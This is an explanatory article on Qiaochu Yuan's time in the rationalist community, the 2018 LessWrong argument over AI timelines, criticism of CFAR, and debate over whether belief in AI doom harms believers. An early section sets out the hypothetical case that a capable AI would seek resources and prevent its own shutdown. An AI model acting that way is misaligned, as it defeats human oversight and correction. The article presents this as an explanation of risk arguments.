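# Qiaochu Yuan's break with the rationalist community and its view of AI doom

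## Who is Qiaochu Yuan, and what did they believe about AI while in the community?

Qiaochu Yuan is a former mathematics graduate student who wrote for years on LessWrong, a website about how to reason well. Yuan belonged to the rationalist community, which formed around the site and the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The community has a large in-person group in Berkeley, California. Many members think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, perhaps quite soon. In 2018 Yuan argued that anyone who expects powerful AI soon should live differently. Yuan has since lost confidence in the estimates behind that argument and given up on the Berkeley community.

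### LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. Its founding essays, which members call the Sequences, teach readers to catch errors in their own thinking, and some discuss how an artificial mind would behave. *Rat Traps*, an Asterisk magazine essay on the rationalists, describes the site as their common room, where they wrote small treatises on decision theory, drew up taxonomies and competed to explain mathematical theorems clearly.

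The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit, ran workshops lasting several days that taught reasoning techniques in person.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally aimed to speed up AI development and turned to the danger from advanced AI only some years later. A commenter in LessWrong's *Open Thread, April 15-30, 2013* (2013) noted that MIRI planned to focus more strongly on mathematical research that year. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits MIRI with taking the risk of predicting relatively short timelines, a high probability of doom and a fast takeoff (a quick jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it). In this community, AI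 timelines are estimates of how many years remain until AI matches or exceeds human ability across the board.

### The argument that AI could end humanity

Yudkowsky and others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued roughly as follows. Human intelligence is not the upper limit, and engineers may one day build a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work. AI research is intellectual work, so such a machine could help build a better one, which could help build the next. Members call a rapid series of these improvements an intelligence explosion.

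Greater ability does not give a system decent aims, though. A chess program that became vastly better at planning would still be planning to win at chess. Nearly any aim is also easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a system that plans well has reason to acquire resources and prevent a shutdown, even without any ill will toward people. Its makers could try to give it aims that match human ones, but nobody has managed to write human values down in full, and a machine that has them slightly wrong and is very good at achieving its aims might leave little that people care about. If it is also stronger than its makers, they may not get a second try.

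It is hard to dispute, at least in principle, that a system's ability and aims can vary independently. It is much less clear whether real systems will turn out to be single-minded maximizers. One commenter under *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, regards a system that maximizes one fixed goal as the most dangerous design possible, and adds that current AIs do not fit that description. The speed of takeoff also matters, since slow improvement would give people time to notice and fix mistakes. The argument also gives no date, so someone can accept every step and still think the outcome is a century away. This is why people in the community spent so much time on timelines.

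### Yuan's roles

Yuan posted as Qiaochu_Yuan and collected nearly 16,000 karma, the site's running total of votes. Their profile describes them as an "occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR" and as "trialing" for what MIRI called its machine learning living library position. As the title suggests, that position was for someone who would absorb the machine-learning literature so that the researchers could consult them. The profile lists no staff post at either organization.

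Yuan was involved with CFAR for years. They wrote about the January 2013 workshop soon afterward and again a year later. By May 2017, CFAR had spent several months training Yuan and other new instructors, who were about to run a workshop in Seattle without the core staff. In March 2018, Yuan and a few volunteers gathered a group of CFAR alumni and had half of them tutor the other half in mathematics, while paying close attention to what was going on. Yuan's own field was mathematics, and they did not publish research on AI risk.

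### What Yuan wrote before the timelines debate

Yuan's best-known post, *Privileging the Question* (2013), starts with political questions that American news media return to repeatedly, such as gun control. Yuan calls these "privileged questions" because somebody has brought them to public attention without good reason, much as a detective might fix on one suspect before finding any evidence. Yuan guesses that news organizations choose questions that attract views, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Privileged questions take attention away from better ones, and the loss is hard to notice because a person can reason impeccably about gun control without asking where the question came from.

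Yuan's remedy is to ask, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?" For the worst privileged questions, the answer is often "nothing". In the post, Yuan mentions existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) only in passing, as something many LessWrong readers would rank among the most important questions. Some readers objected that the test would rule out curiosity, and Yuan edited the post to exempt it. Another objected that people should work on problems they are well placed to solve, since a hundred chemists working on the most important problem would get in each other's way. Yuan was torn, and worried that sticking to one's strengths could become an excuse for never branching out.

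Yuan took a similarly practical view of other people's beliefs. In comments on the site, Yuan suggested that most people do not have beliefs in LessWrong's sense of the word, and mostly repeat what they hear from people they like. Yuan thought it more useful to look at what people do. An atheist who asks what religious people believe might conclude that they are dumb, but one who asks what they do might notice how strongly members of their communities support each other.

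Yuan was also wary of what LessWrong was teaching. Most people pick up their habits from the surrounding culture, and long selection has removed most of the obviously harmful ones. Yuan calls following such habits a low-variance strategy because it rarely leads to overwhelming success but avoids many disasters. LessWrong-style rationality is high-variance because it means rethinking everything. Even people who are good at it can get much better or much worse results than they would from the standard habits, and Yuan gives joining a cult as the stereotypical bad result. Yuan thought most people were probably reasonable to be put off by this approach.

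In a shorter, related comment, Yuan wrote that below a certain level of skill, believing arguments exposes a person to "bad epistemic luck", and that a bias toward the status quo protects against it. The idea is that if someone cannot tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, but acts on whatever persuades them, their beliefs and actions depend on which arguments they happen to meet. Yuan did not apply this to AI risk in either comment, but it fits the subject fairly well, because the case for catastrophe is a long chain of argument with very large consequences for anyone who acts on it.

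*Against utility functions* (2014) applies the same worry to utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome. An agent choosing under uncertainty weights each number by the outcome's probability and takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms will choose as if it had such a function. Yuan wanted people to stop using the idea in discussions of human ethics. In Yuan's account, the milder problem is that people who think they know their own utility function say bizarre things about what it requires, and the more serious one is that some then do those things. Yuan pointed out that LessWrong's founding essays had introduced utility functions to help people reason about AI behavior, and that human behavior was a different matter.

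In the comments, Yuan added that the theorem tacitly assumes that an agent knows its probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision, can compute them in time to act, and makes one plan at the outset for all eternity. One reader answered that the single plan is mathematically harmless, since it can list in advance what to do after every possible piece of news, but granted that the list might become impossibly long. Yuan replied that humans do not even approximately work this way. Another reader pointed out that the theorem itself assumes none of this, and that Yuan was describing an agent that explicitly calculates its utilities. This reader was right about the theorem, but the objection weakens Yuan's main point less, because that point was about people who try to run the calculation on their own lives.

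By early 2018 Yuan considered feeling very important. *Are you the rider or the elephant?* (2018) uses a common metaphor for the mind, in which the elephant is the fast, intuitive, emotional part and the rider is the slow, verbal, deliberate part. Yuan had met many people, including at introductory CFAR workshops, who identified with the rider and treated the elephant as an annoying pet. Yuan identified mostly with the elephant and thought of the rider as "at best a helpful advisor". They also believed that people can communicate some important things, including things about rationality, only at the level of the elephant.

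One critic called this a hippie dream, arguing that people who practice suppressing their verbal, critical side tend to pick up bad habits, while debate makes people stronger because others push back. Yuan conceded that many people get stuck in a bad stage, but claimed to be mostly past it and better at reading people as a result. A third participant agreed that Yuan had become more fun to talk to, but said two other people had become much worse company, probably through the same kind of practice.

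There is little record of Yuan's views on AI from these years. In March 2018 Yuan shared *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report by Jeffrey Ding on China's AI strategy that draws on translated policy documents and proposes an index of national AI potential. Sharing it shows an interest in AI policy, but Yuan's post only passed on a description of the report. The best source for what Yuan thought about the danger of AI is an argument from two weeks later.

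### The 2018 exchange about timelines

Ben Pace (2018), in *A Sketch of Good Communication*, complained that people worried about AI kept asking each other by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. He thought the interesting part was the causal model behind the answer. One person might have a theory of how the brain learns and whether current machine-learning methods already contain the key insights. Another might count new PhDs and the computing power each gets. Two people can agree on a date and still recommend contradictory strategies. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson had different timelines, but Pace thought comparing their dates was a distraction because their pictures of what was happening differed so much.

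*A Sketch of Good Communication* therefore proposes that people who disagree first learn each other's models of the world, then combine them, and only then settle on a new probability. The result need not fall between their two starting numbers. Pace also warns against agreeing with an expert's number while one's own model still implies a different one. Pace thinks the worst response is to notice the conflict and throw out the model, because a person who does that can no longer notice when they are confused.

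Yuan agreed in a comment that discarding one's model is "not great", but disputed that timelines were uninteresting, calling them "the decision-relevant question". For example, Yuan argued, if the time left is short enough, saving for retirement becomes pointless, having children may become morally irresponsible, and risky activities such as skydiving or motorcycling become more worthwhile because a person has fewer expected minutes of life to lose.

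This reasoning applies the test from *Privileging the Question* to AI. Yuan's answer was that one would do quite a lot with a date. The reasoning is also close to the kind of calculation that *Against utility functions* had warned about.

For example, an activity might carry a one-in-a-million chance of death (the figures here are illustrative, not Yuan's). Someone with 50 years left has about 26 million minutes to live, so the activity shortens their expected life by about 26 minutes. With 10 years left, the loss is about 5 minutes. If they value the activity as much as 15 minutes of life, the risk is worth taking when they expect to live 10 more years but not when they expect 50.

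That follows only if the arrival of AI means death, however, and a timeline is an estimate of when AI arrives. Suppose AI arrives in exactly 10 years and either kills everyone or leaves this person the other 40 years they would have had. The cost of the activity then depends on how likely the bad outcome is:

| Chance that AI kills everyone in year 10 | Expected years left | Expected cost of the risk |
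|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | about 5 minutes |
| 50% | 30 | about 16 minutes |
| 10% | 46 | about 24 minutes |
| 0% | 50 | about 26 minutes |

In the last row, the date makes no difference. The argument therefore needs both a short timeline and a high chance of doom. A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has almost no reason to take up motorcycling because of AI, however soon they expect it.

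Being wrong about timelines also does the most harm in the decisions they seem to affect most. Misjudging one skydive wastes a few expected minutes of life. Someone who stops saving at 35 because they expect to live ten more years, and is alive and poor at 75, has made a much bigger mistake. So has someone who wanted children and let the chance go by.

Yuan said they had never produced a timeline from a model. They made their estimates by using something like Focusing, a technique for attending to vague bodily feelings until they can be put into words, and checking which numbers felt right. Yuan described this as the last step of advice they credited to Yudkowsky: do the math, then burn it and go with your gut.

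Pace answered that timelines were useful to discuss but should not be the main topic, and named three unknowns that affect the date and matter more for strategy. The first is whether current machine-learning methods can reach human-level AI. If they can, simple extrapolation gives a rough date, and it becomes clearer which safety research to pursue and where to look for researchers. The second is how flexible the American, Russian and Chinese governments are, which affects how much they could speed things up and how far safety advocates should work with them. The third is whether an intelligence explosion would be local or spread out, since a local one could already be under way unseen. Pace objected above all to calling timelines "the" most important question, and doubted that they were even in the top five. Pace accepted that people should trust intuitions they cannot fully explain, but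 thought the math was worth doing first.

Pace and Yuan seem to have had different decisions in mind. Pace was thinking about people who want to reduce the risk, and it matters a great deal to them why AI might arrive in 2040. Someone deciding whether to put money in a pension mainly needs to know whether they will live to spend it. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Enough about AI timelines*, goes further in Pace's direction and argues that most changes in the forecasts do not matter to anyone who already has a strong plan for reducing the danger. That argument does little to help someone decide about a pension. Pace's point about models still applies to Yuan's method, because it is hard to tell how much a piece of AI news should change a number that came from a feeling.

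Ben Hoffman, who wrote on LessWrong as Benquo, was harsher. Hoffman thought a method like Yuan's was unsuited to building a shared picture of the world and would produce an answer shaped by a person's incentives, mostly social ones. Yuan replied that it did not feel that way, and that they were doing something closer to imagining that 30 years had passed with everyone still alive and asking how surprised they would be. (This question combines the date of AI with the chance of doom, so it does give the figure that the risk calculation needs.) Yuan admitted that they had offered no evidence beyond their own word and did not expect others to take their numbers very seriously. Hoffman found this method substantially better, but would still be surprised if a feeling that came from a real model of the world were so hard to explain.

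Hoffman also said that Yuan's comment helped explain why people see the rationalists as "just another apocalypse cult". Hoffman argued that someone who took the danger literally would ask how to make the transition to powerful AI go well and what part they might play in it, whereas Yuan seemed to take the end as given and ask only how soon. This confused Yuan, who thought the strategic discussions were clearly good and important. But Yuan had noticed that people often fail to connect their timelines with their daily lives, and for several years had been asking people whether they were saving for retirement, to see who was "putting their money where their mouth is".

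Hoffman was not satisfied, and wrote that factions often hold together by sharing a sense of how much the future counts. A leader whom followers already trust can then win more deference by persuading them that time is short, as wartime governments and doomsday cults do. Yuan withdrew the word "the" as "much too strong", but objected to what they took as an indirect accusation of seeking deference. One commenter suggested that Hoffman had only been describing how the community looks to people who think it a cult. Another took Hoffman to mean that some people who talk about short timelines are partly and unconsciously motivated by a desire for deference, and that Yuan's intuitions might be shaped by living among them. Hoffman confirmed the second reading.

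Neither of them could prove the point. Yuan had only introspection, which is weak evidence against an unconscious influence, and Hoffman offered a general pattern without showing that it applied to Yuan. Yuan described one relevant case elsewhere, in a comment about Arbital, an online project for explaining mathematics. When someone asked them in 2016 to write for it, they said they would think about it and wrote almost nothing. Looking back, Yuan attributed their response partly to mild social pressure to be enthusiastic, and said that in 2016 they had been worse at noticing what dissatisfied them. Much less was at stake than with AI doom, but the case shows that Yuan could go along with a group's enthusiasm and see it clearly only later. Yuan did change their mind about timelines, and came to think the estimates were "mostly just noise".

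## Why did Yuan give up on the Berkeley community and its methods?

Besides having doubts about timelines, Yuan gave up on the Berkeley community as a possible home around 2019. Yuan also came to think that CFAR's techniques missed the problems that most often keep people stuck.

### The Village and the Mission

Yuan gave their view of Berkeley in a comment on Raymond Arnold's *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019). Arnold, a community organizer who had moved to Berkeley, thought people came there mainly for the Village, a home among like-minded people, or the Mission, the effort to secure a good future for humanity. The Mission also includes relieving suffering and fixing broken institutions, but the Village formed around people who had noticed that hardly anyone was working on the danger from AI.

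Over the previous decade the Mission had gained serious organizations, while the Village had very few. Arnold thought this was mostly for good reason, since anyone able to build a village could probably also do Mission work. But the community seemed to have a single status ladder, from newcomers with no friends to people who deal regularly with billionaires. Someone who would feel secure in an ordinary social circle could feel like a failure in Berkeley. Friendships also suffered because everyone was busy. Arnold wanted a second ladder, so that a person could earn respect just by being good for the Village.

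Arnold did not want to separate the Village from the Mission, though. Several atheist groups had tried to build something like a church, and Arnold thought they failed because they had no shared story or aims. The Berkeley Village got much of its energy from the Mission and probably would not work without it. Arnold also admitted that the Mission "cannot offer psychological safety", because it sometimes requires telling people that they are not good enough or that their project is doing harm. Relying on the Mission may therefore make the Village a hard place to live.

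Yuan was much more pessimistic and had "mostly given up" on the Berkeley community as a village. They thought it had mostly attracted people who were bad at village life, and that this had caused the recent awful things there, which Yuan did not specify. Yuan also saw something toxic or dysfunctional deep in the community and connected it with the Mission's effect on people's psychology. They were not very hopeful about showing this clearly to even half of the community, let alone fixing it.

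Yuan had written a 20-page document that February describing the problem in more detail. They shared it privately and did not plan to publish it, but hoped to write a public second draft. They later added that a fair number of people, especially community organizers, had asked for a copy, and that the response had been pretty positive. Because the document is not public, the comment gives Yuan's conclusions without most of their reasoning.

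Several people replied only to ask for the document, including someone who was building up a rationalist group in Denver and wanted to know what could go wrong. Another person roughly agreed that Yuan was pointing at something real and important, but felt less affected by it and did not think it applied to everyone. This person suspected "competing access needs", meaning that people can need incompatible things from the same place. For example, one member might depend on the Mission for a sense of purpose, while another needs a home where nobody asks whether they are doing enough. If so, Yuan may have been right about the harm to some people but not about the community as a whole.

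### Was the Mission to blame?

Yuan's comment does not explain how the Mission does its damage, but another commenter on *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* suggested one way. A person whose salary depends on the Mission may come to feel that it is good because it feeds them, and that an attack on it is an attack on their income. If their home depends on it too, they have even more to lose by changing their mind. This commenter guessed that fewer than ten people in the community had the mental training to avoid thinking this way.

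Arnold thought this was the strongest argument for a village that does not center on the Mission. But a community has to organize around something, and Arnold expected its members to become too attached to whatever that was. Arnold's best guess was that the Village should center on seeking the truth, and that its members should feel a little pressure to have an informed opinion about the Mission but none to support it.

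The commenter's mechanism is plausible, and it resembles Ben Hoffman's earlier suspicion that social incentives were shaping people's timelines. But it would apply just as well to a church or a political party that employs its own believers. It is a reason to distrust what people in Berkeley say about the Mission, but not to think they are worse off than people in other close-knit causes.

Yuan's claim about who came to Berkeley is harder to assess, because they didn't compare the community with any other group. dubsartur's *Weird Internet Communities* quotes a 2017 essay by Sarah Constantin, who thought the community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos" and called it a haven for outcasts. A place like that will probably attract many people who have had trouble fitting in elsewhere, which gives Yuan's claim some support. But people who have struggled elsewhere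 are not necessarily bad at looking after each other, and Constantin's description makes Berkeley sound like a real home for some of them. Arnold was worried about numbers, arguing that a village has limited resources and cannot take care of everybody, so it needs some kind of barrier to entry.

Another commenter blamed material conditions. Most settlements in history were temporary, like mining towns and garrisons, and the close villages people now admire are the few that lasted. The commenter thought those villages had several industries and a lot of intermarriage, and were not constantly under siege. The Berkeley rationalists worked mostly in tech or on the Mission. If this is right, the community would have struggled even if its members had been very good at village life.

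Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen small groups connected with the rationalists that held very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no real harm, but one, the Zizians, is linked to six violent deaths. These cases make it difficult to dismiss Yuan's sense that something was wrong, but they don't show whether the cause was the Mission, the kind of people who joined, or a few unusually manipulative leaders.

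### What Yuan thought CFAR's techniques missed

Yuan's complaint about CFAR began with their own experience. They wrote that for years they had gradually become averse to every CFAR technique they tried, so they never used any on their own. They doubted they were the only one.

Yuan was replying to someone who coached people through emotional problems and used the term "meta-issues" for patterns that stop people from examining their other problems. One client might be so intent on being a good student that they can't accurately report whether an exercise is working. Another might ask for help and then deny having any problems. Yuan recognized this from their own experience and found it ironic that CFAR's techniques had never gone "meta enough" to catch such patterns systematically. The omission would matter a great deal, because an exercise in honest self-examination does little for someone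 unconsciously trying to please the instructor.

When Yuan earlier described what they got out of a CFAR camp, one reader suggested that the benefit came mainly from the company of intelligent, like-minded people. Someone from CFAR disagreed, saying that the techniques were a means of teaching something else, and that people learned it much more at CFAR workshops than in similar company elsewhere. If so, Yuan could have dropped every technique and still have learned what CFAR wanted to teach, but it is then hard to say what would count as the training failing.

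Yuan credited two other practices, circling and the bio-emotive framework, with helping them. In circling, a facilitator helps the members of a group notice how they are reacting to each other in the moment. Yuan warned that unskilled facilitators can stir up painful feelings without resolving them and, at worst, do real damage. The bio-emotive framework, as Yuan used it, involves tracing a present emotional reaction back to a related memory. Yuan was describing their own experience, and nobody measured the effects.

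CFAR and the practices Yuan preferred both involved other people, but Yuan came to see the group as essential. They wrote that they were done with "individual rationality" and that it was now "group rationality or nothing". One example was how people set an intention together at authentic relating workshops, which teach people to connect more openly. Someone asks whether everyone agrees to hold the intention, and people raise their hands and look around the room. Afterward they remind each other of it and reward each other for following it. Yuan found that this took almost no willpower. In their view, willpower often comes from an "inner tyrant", an internal version of the parents and teachers who once made a person do things, and other parts of the person may eventually rebel against it.

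Yuan distrusted the community's ambition for a related reason. They thought ambition usually serves some deeper need, such as feeling special, being liked or having power over others, and suggested watching what people do when they fail. Someone who immediately looks for another way to feel special when their grand project collapses was probably pursuing it for that reason. Yuan considered compassion the cleanest motive they had found, and was "quite concerned" that it was not behind most of the ambition among rationalists and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Yuan said that they too had mainly wanted to feel special and be liked for most of their time there.

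That does not make anyone's work on AI useless, since a person can do good research out of vanity. It matters more for a community that is also meant to be a home. People who need to feel special are competing for something most of them can't have, particularly if the community offers only one way to gain status.

### How CFAR explained its own shortcomings

In *Comment reply* (2022), Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, discusses why CFAR made less progress than its staff had hoped. She calls the post personal guesswork, but several of its points are close to Yuan's criticism.

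One of these is motive. Salamon thinks participants often wanted to feel cool or win a teacher's approval, while instructors wanted influence. Even if unconscious, these motives could affect which techniques people liked, and CFAR kept or dropped material largely based on whether staff found it convincing and whether students seemed to like it and change. It did much less to check whether the material helped anyone make lasting progress on a difficult problem outside the classroom.

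Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the teaching honest. But staff would need years to learn whether a technique helped prevent an AI catastrophe, while they could see right away whether it made people more likely to take up AI safety work or defer to MIRI. Between 2018 and 2020, at workshops held partly to recruit for MIRI, Salamon avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept quiet about disagreements with MIRI. This account is much more specific than Yuan's remark about the Mission and people's psychology, and it comes from someone who believed in the Mission.

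The clearest example is internal double crux, a technique Salamon developed in which a person holds a conversation between their gut expectations and their abstract beliefs until they reach a view that fits both. Salamon took many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk. The technique became prominent at two CFAR programs largely because it seemed to persuade people to take the risk seriously. Salamon now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe. One person, whom Salamon calls Bob, had burned out badly on AI safety work. After a session, Bob was no longer very worried and returned to the work, but burned out again about a year later.

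A single case proves little, since Bob might have gone back anyway, but Salamon had several similar stories. Salamon guesses that verbal reasoning was overpowering less verbal parts of the mind, even when the reasoning was wrong. Yuan had made a similar point in 2018 about people who identify with the rider and ignore the elephant.

Salamon also thinks the workshops helped many people, both directly and through the friends and collaborators they met. Yuan thought CFAR's techniques had not gone deep enough into the psyche, but Salamon draws almost the opposite lesson from its problems. Salamon thinks that people who try to rearrange their minds are likely to make mistakes they cannot see, because they are changing the faculties they would need to notice them. Salamon therefore wanted later workshops to keep people's attention on building things and investigating the outside world.

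This is a serious problem for Yuan's alternatives as well. Someone who comes out of an intense group practice feeling more honest and motivated may be right, but the practice has also changed the person making the judgment. Salamon's approach has the advantage that the outside world can prove people wrong, but someone who cannot admit to a problem may not be able to learn from that evidence either.

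Other insiders gave different explanations. A former CFAR employee replied that such an ambitious project was likely to fail in some way, that there may not have been enough suitable people to train, and that training might take ten years to show results. They also thought CFAR had given in to powerful habits of thought in mainstream culture, partly out of cowardice. Salamon agreed that this was important.

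Insiders also disagreed about CFAR's honesty. In a later discussion, Salamon conceded that its public statements had been "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way", because they encouraged people with conflicting hopes to think CFAR would fulfill them all. Someone who worked there from 2017 to 2021 denied that this described their own public statements, and said the staff had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on priorities. Leah, who taught there for a year, remembered that some colleagues clearly saw the job as their best way to reduce existential risk, but she had joined for other reasons.

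After about five years of inactivity, CFAR announced two pilot workshops and asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to show that it was not trying to be the one official place for such work. Leah understood the new CFAR to be more focused on exploration than on turning thoughtful people into potential AI safety researchers.

### Postrationalism

Around 2014 or 2015, several years before Yuan's comment, a few other people in Berkeley who had become frustrated started a book club that met every two or three weeks. They had watched friends go through CFAR's training without getting much better at reaching their goals, and wanted to know what was missing. They read a tennis manual that is also largely about Zen, a book on improvisational theater, and the psychologist Robert Kegan's work on how adults' ways of understanding the world develop. They concluded that working out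 how to live is not enough, and people also have to make good reasoning part of their habits and physical experience.

Their circle helped start what people now call postrationalism. In *Rational Magic*, Tara Isabella Burton describes the postrationalists as a loose online subculture of former rationalists and members of neighboring communities. They became disillusioned because goals such as reducing AI risk seemed to leave too little room for the hard-to-quantify parts of a good life. Burton also sees them as newly open to religion and mysticism.

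Many rationalists reply that rationality already includes whatever works, so there is nothing to go beyond. The member who got the Berkeley circle using the word "postrationalist" agrees in principle, but thinks many rationalists act as if enough careful thought could replace experience. This member soon regretted the label, because people who never learned to reason carefully can use it as an excuse. Yudkowsky complained in 2020 that the postrationalists had no shared thesis to criticize.

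Like the circle, Yuan was disappointed with CFAR and interested in emotion and the body. But accounts of the circle do not list Yuan as a member, and someone can hold these views without being a postrationalist.

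## What did Yuan later say against the doom framing, and how did others answer?

Yuan took back their earlier view of timelines in a two-sentence LessWrong comment. They said they had become a lot more pessimistic about the estimates, which they now thought were "mostly just noise". They gave no reasons and did not mention the danger from AI.

Someone can distrust forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and still expect it to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky does. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that people almost never time a new technology correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Some people foresaw heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years beforehand, people were still saying that each was 50 years off, and others had announced them decades too early. Similarly, someone can worry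 that a lab accident will eventually cause a pandemic without being able to say that one will start in November 2019.

One critic objected that Yudkowsky had implied some dates too, citing a bet about 2030 and a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten.

Yuan's doubts undermine the 2018 argument about retirement savings, children and skydiving, because that argument depends on a date for AI's arrival. But they aren't evidence that AI is further away. If the estimates are noise, AI could come in 5 years or in 50, and nobody can tell which, so people should probably keep saving.

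### What Yuan told Bloomberg

Yuan said more about the effects of believing in doom to the journalist Ellen Huet, whose article on the rationalists and effective altruists appeared in Bloomberg in March 2023. A LessWrong post, *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, reproduces the passages about Yuan. By Huet's account, Yuan began spending time with the rationalists in 2013, while studying for a PhD in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. After seriously considering that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, Yuan left the program, gave up on retirement planning and drifted away from old friends who were not devoting themselves to preventing it. So when Yuan asked other people whether they saved for retirement, Yuan was probably checking whether they had also given up planning for it.

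Yuan told Huet that the group had an unspoken sense of being "cosmically significant", the chosen people who could see the truth and save the world. Yuan also said that someone who convinces people they are helping to prevent the end of the world can get them to do "all sorts of crazy stuff", and that thinking in those terms "really distorts your ability to care about anything else".

In 2018, Yuan objected to Ben Hoffman's remark about doomsday cults. Five years later, Yuan was making much the same point about the community.

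People who reject the doom framing may think that the arguments for catastrophe fail, that catastrophe is less likely than the community believes, that the belief harms people who hold it, or that it spreads because of how it makes people feel. Yuan's remarks to Huet are mostly about harm. They also help explain the belief's appeal, since many people would like to be cosmically significant. But Yuan did not point out a mistake in the argument for catastrophe or give Huet a probability for it.

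In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the arguments for doom directly. They are hardly neutral, because they wrote for the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that AI safety has no standard argument or single text to answer. One reader replied that Yudkowsky's early essays had already answered people who insist that only empirical evidence counts. This dispute is about whether AI will kill everyone, which doesn't depend on whether the belief has harmed anyone.

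Yuan is one person, but Anna Salamon saw similar harm in many others. Over 12 years, she talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take the possibility of superhuman AI seriously, and guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some no longer felt entitled to rest or free time. They agonized over whether buying a hot cocoa meant they didn't care, or went to the beach because it was on their to-do list and couldn't enjoy it. Salamon's account is useful because she thinks the danger is real and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm of believing in it.

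It is harder to say how much of what happened to Yuan was due to AI. Huet's account makes AI sound like the whole reason Yuan left graduate school. But Yuan wrote in a LessWrong comment that they had coasted on raw intelligence until about their second year there and had never needed much skill at following through. They also suspected that part of them had not found their various projects worth committing to. Yuan might have left mathematics anyway, although believing the world was ending would have made leaving easier.

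Whether a sacrifice counts as harm also depends partly on whether the belief behind it is true. If AI were certain to kill everyone in 20 years and Yuan could help prevent it, giving up a mathematics degree would be a small sacrifice. Losing the ability to care about anything else would still be bad, and it might make a person worse at the work.

Nobody in the LessWrong discussion of Huet's article answered Yuan by name. People mostly argued about the article's reports of sexual misconduct, which some thought it had framed unfairly and others thought the community was minimizing. One commenter made an argument relevant to the doom framing, that if rationalists behave no worse than the population they come from, tunnel vision about AI isn't needed to explain their bad behavior. This is a fair objection to Huet, who goes straight from Yuan's remark about not caring to the mistreatment of women,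 but it doesn't affect what Yuan said about their own life.

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave Huet a more ordinary explanation of how the belief spreads. In her account, when high-status people called AI risk vital, others deferred to them because agreement got them into the "cool kids group", a process that doesn't require anyone to be afraid of AI.

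### Valentine's argument that fear drives the belief

The fullest case that belief in AI doom spreads for emotional reasons comes from two LessWrong posts by Valentine, another former CFAR instructor, rather than from Yuan.

*Here's the exit* compares fear of AI to an addiction. In Valentine's view, an alcoholic often drinks to numb a feeling that seems intolerable, such as inadequacy, and keeps drinking because alcohol doesn't remove the cause. Frightening thoughts about AI can work the same way, keeping the mind busy and the body alarmed while some older pain goes unexamined. Valentine thinks the alarm itself is a sign of this, because a danger that will not arrive within minutes should not set off a fight-or-flight response. To get sober, a person has to face the original pain until they no longer want to escape it.

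Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that deep-rooted fear often leads to bad decisions and that it helps to pay attention to the body. But he thought Valentine seemed to be offering a false choice between leaving the game and continuing to play, since people have probably done almost all of history's important work while still coming to terms with their emotions. Another commenter had seen several friends get stuck because they thought they had to fix their trauma before doing anything else, a belief that can paralyze a person as thoroughly as fear of AI.

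Valentine answered that the claim was only about the particular pattern that produces this fear, and that nobody had to be fully healed first. Valentine saw basically no point in anyone working on AI risk unless they got rid of that pattern, or at least learned to notice it and stop it from steering them. Ngo still thought this was too all-or-nothing. He seems to be right, since a frightened researcher can find a real flaw in a model and a calm colleague can check it.

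Several readers said the description did not fit them. One had none of the feelings it described and still believed AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A second agreed, and would much rather have spent their life building new things than preventing a disaster. A third worried that they were not frightened enough to really believe in the danger. They tried picturing the end of the world to test the belief, and felt a calm sadness. But another reader recognized their former self in the post and said the advice would have been tremendously good for them, though they too still thought AI might kill everyone.

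So people can believe in AI doom without being afraid, and those who are afraid can get over it and still hold the belief. Even if someone's fear began in childhood and later became a fear of AI, the danger could be real. To find out, they would have to look at the arguments about AI rather than the source of their feelings.

One hostile reader complained that Valentine's argument could be used against anything a person cares about, even the Red Sox, because any disagreement could be blamed on the addiction. A more sympathetic critic would have welcomed a narrower claim, that some people feel strongly about AI because of unrelated pain. A third asked for a list of perhaps a dozen signs, so that people could check themselves and someone could count the results. Without something like that, it is hard to know whether Valentine was describing most of the community or a small part of it. Valentine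 told one of the harsher critics that they had a point, but strongly disagreed with their view of the post's purpose.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) is more careful. It adds that how widely a prediction spreads depends partly on how much doom it can plausibly include. It proposes that if 2028 comes and life still feels basically the same, people who were worried because of such predictions should stop and reconsider.

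Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the date was much too early. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not be much evidence against them. Valentine had not known this, because almost everything they heard was about the next few years. Habryka agreed that very short timelines get more than their share of attention, but thought there was a good reason: in those cases, people need to act now. Another commenter replied that this is probably not why the short forecasts spread. Even if early dates deserve extra attention, fear is unlikely to lead people to give them the right amount.

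One reader who favored relaxing thought Valentine's advice could be backwards, and that people should relax more now and work hardest as the end gets near, when effort might matter most. Another asked why anyone should wait until 2028. This reader had taken about a decade to get over the despair of learning about such dangers, and had become happier and more productive without giving up the work.

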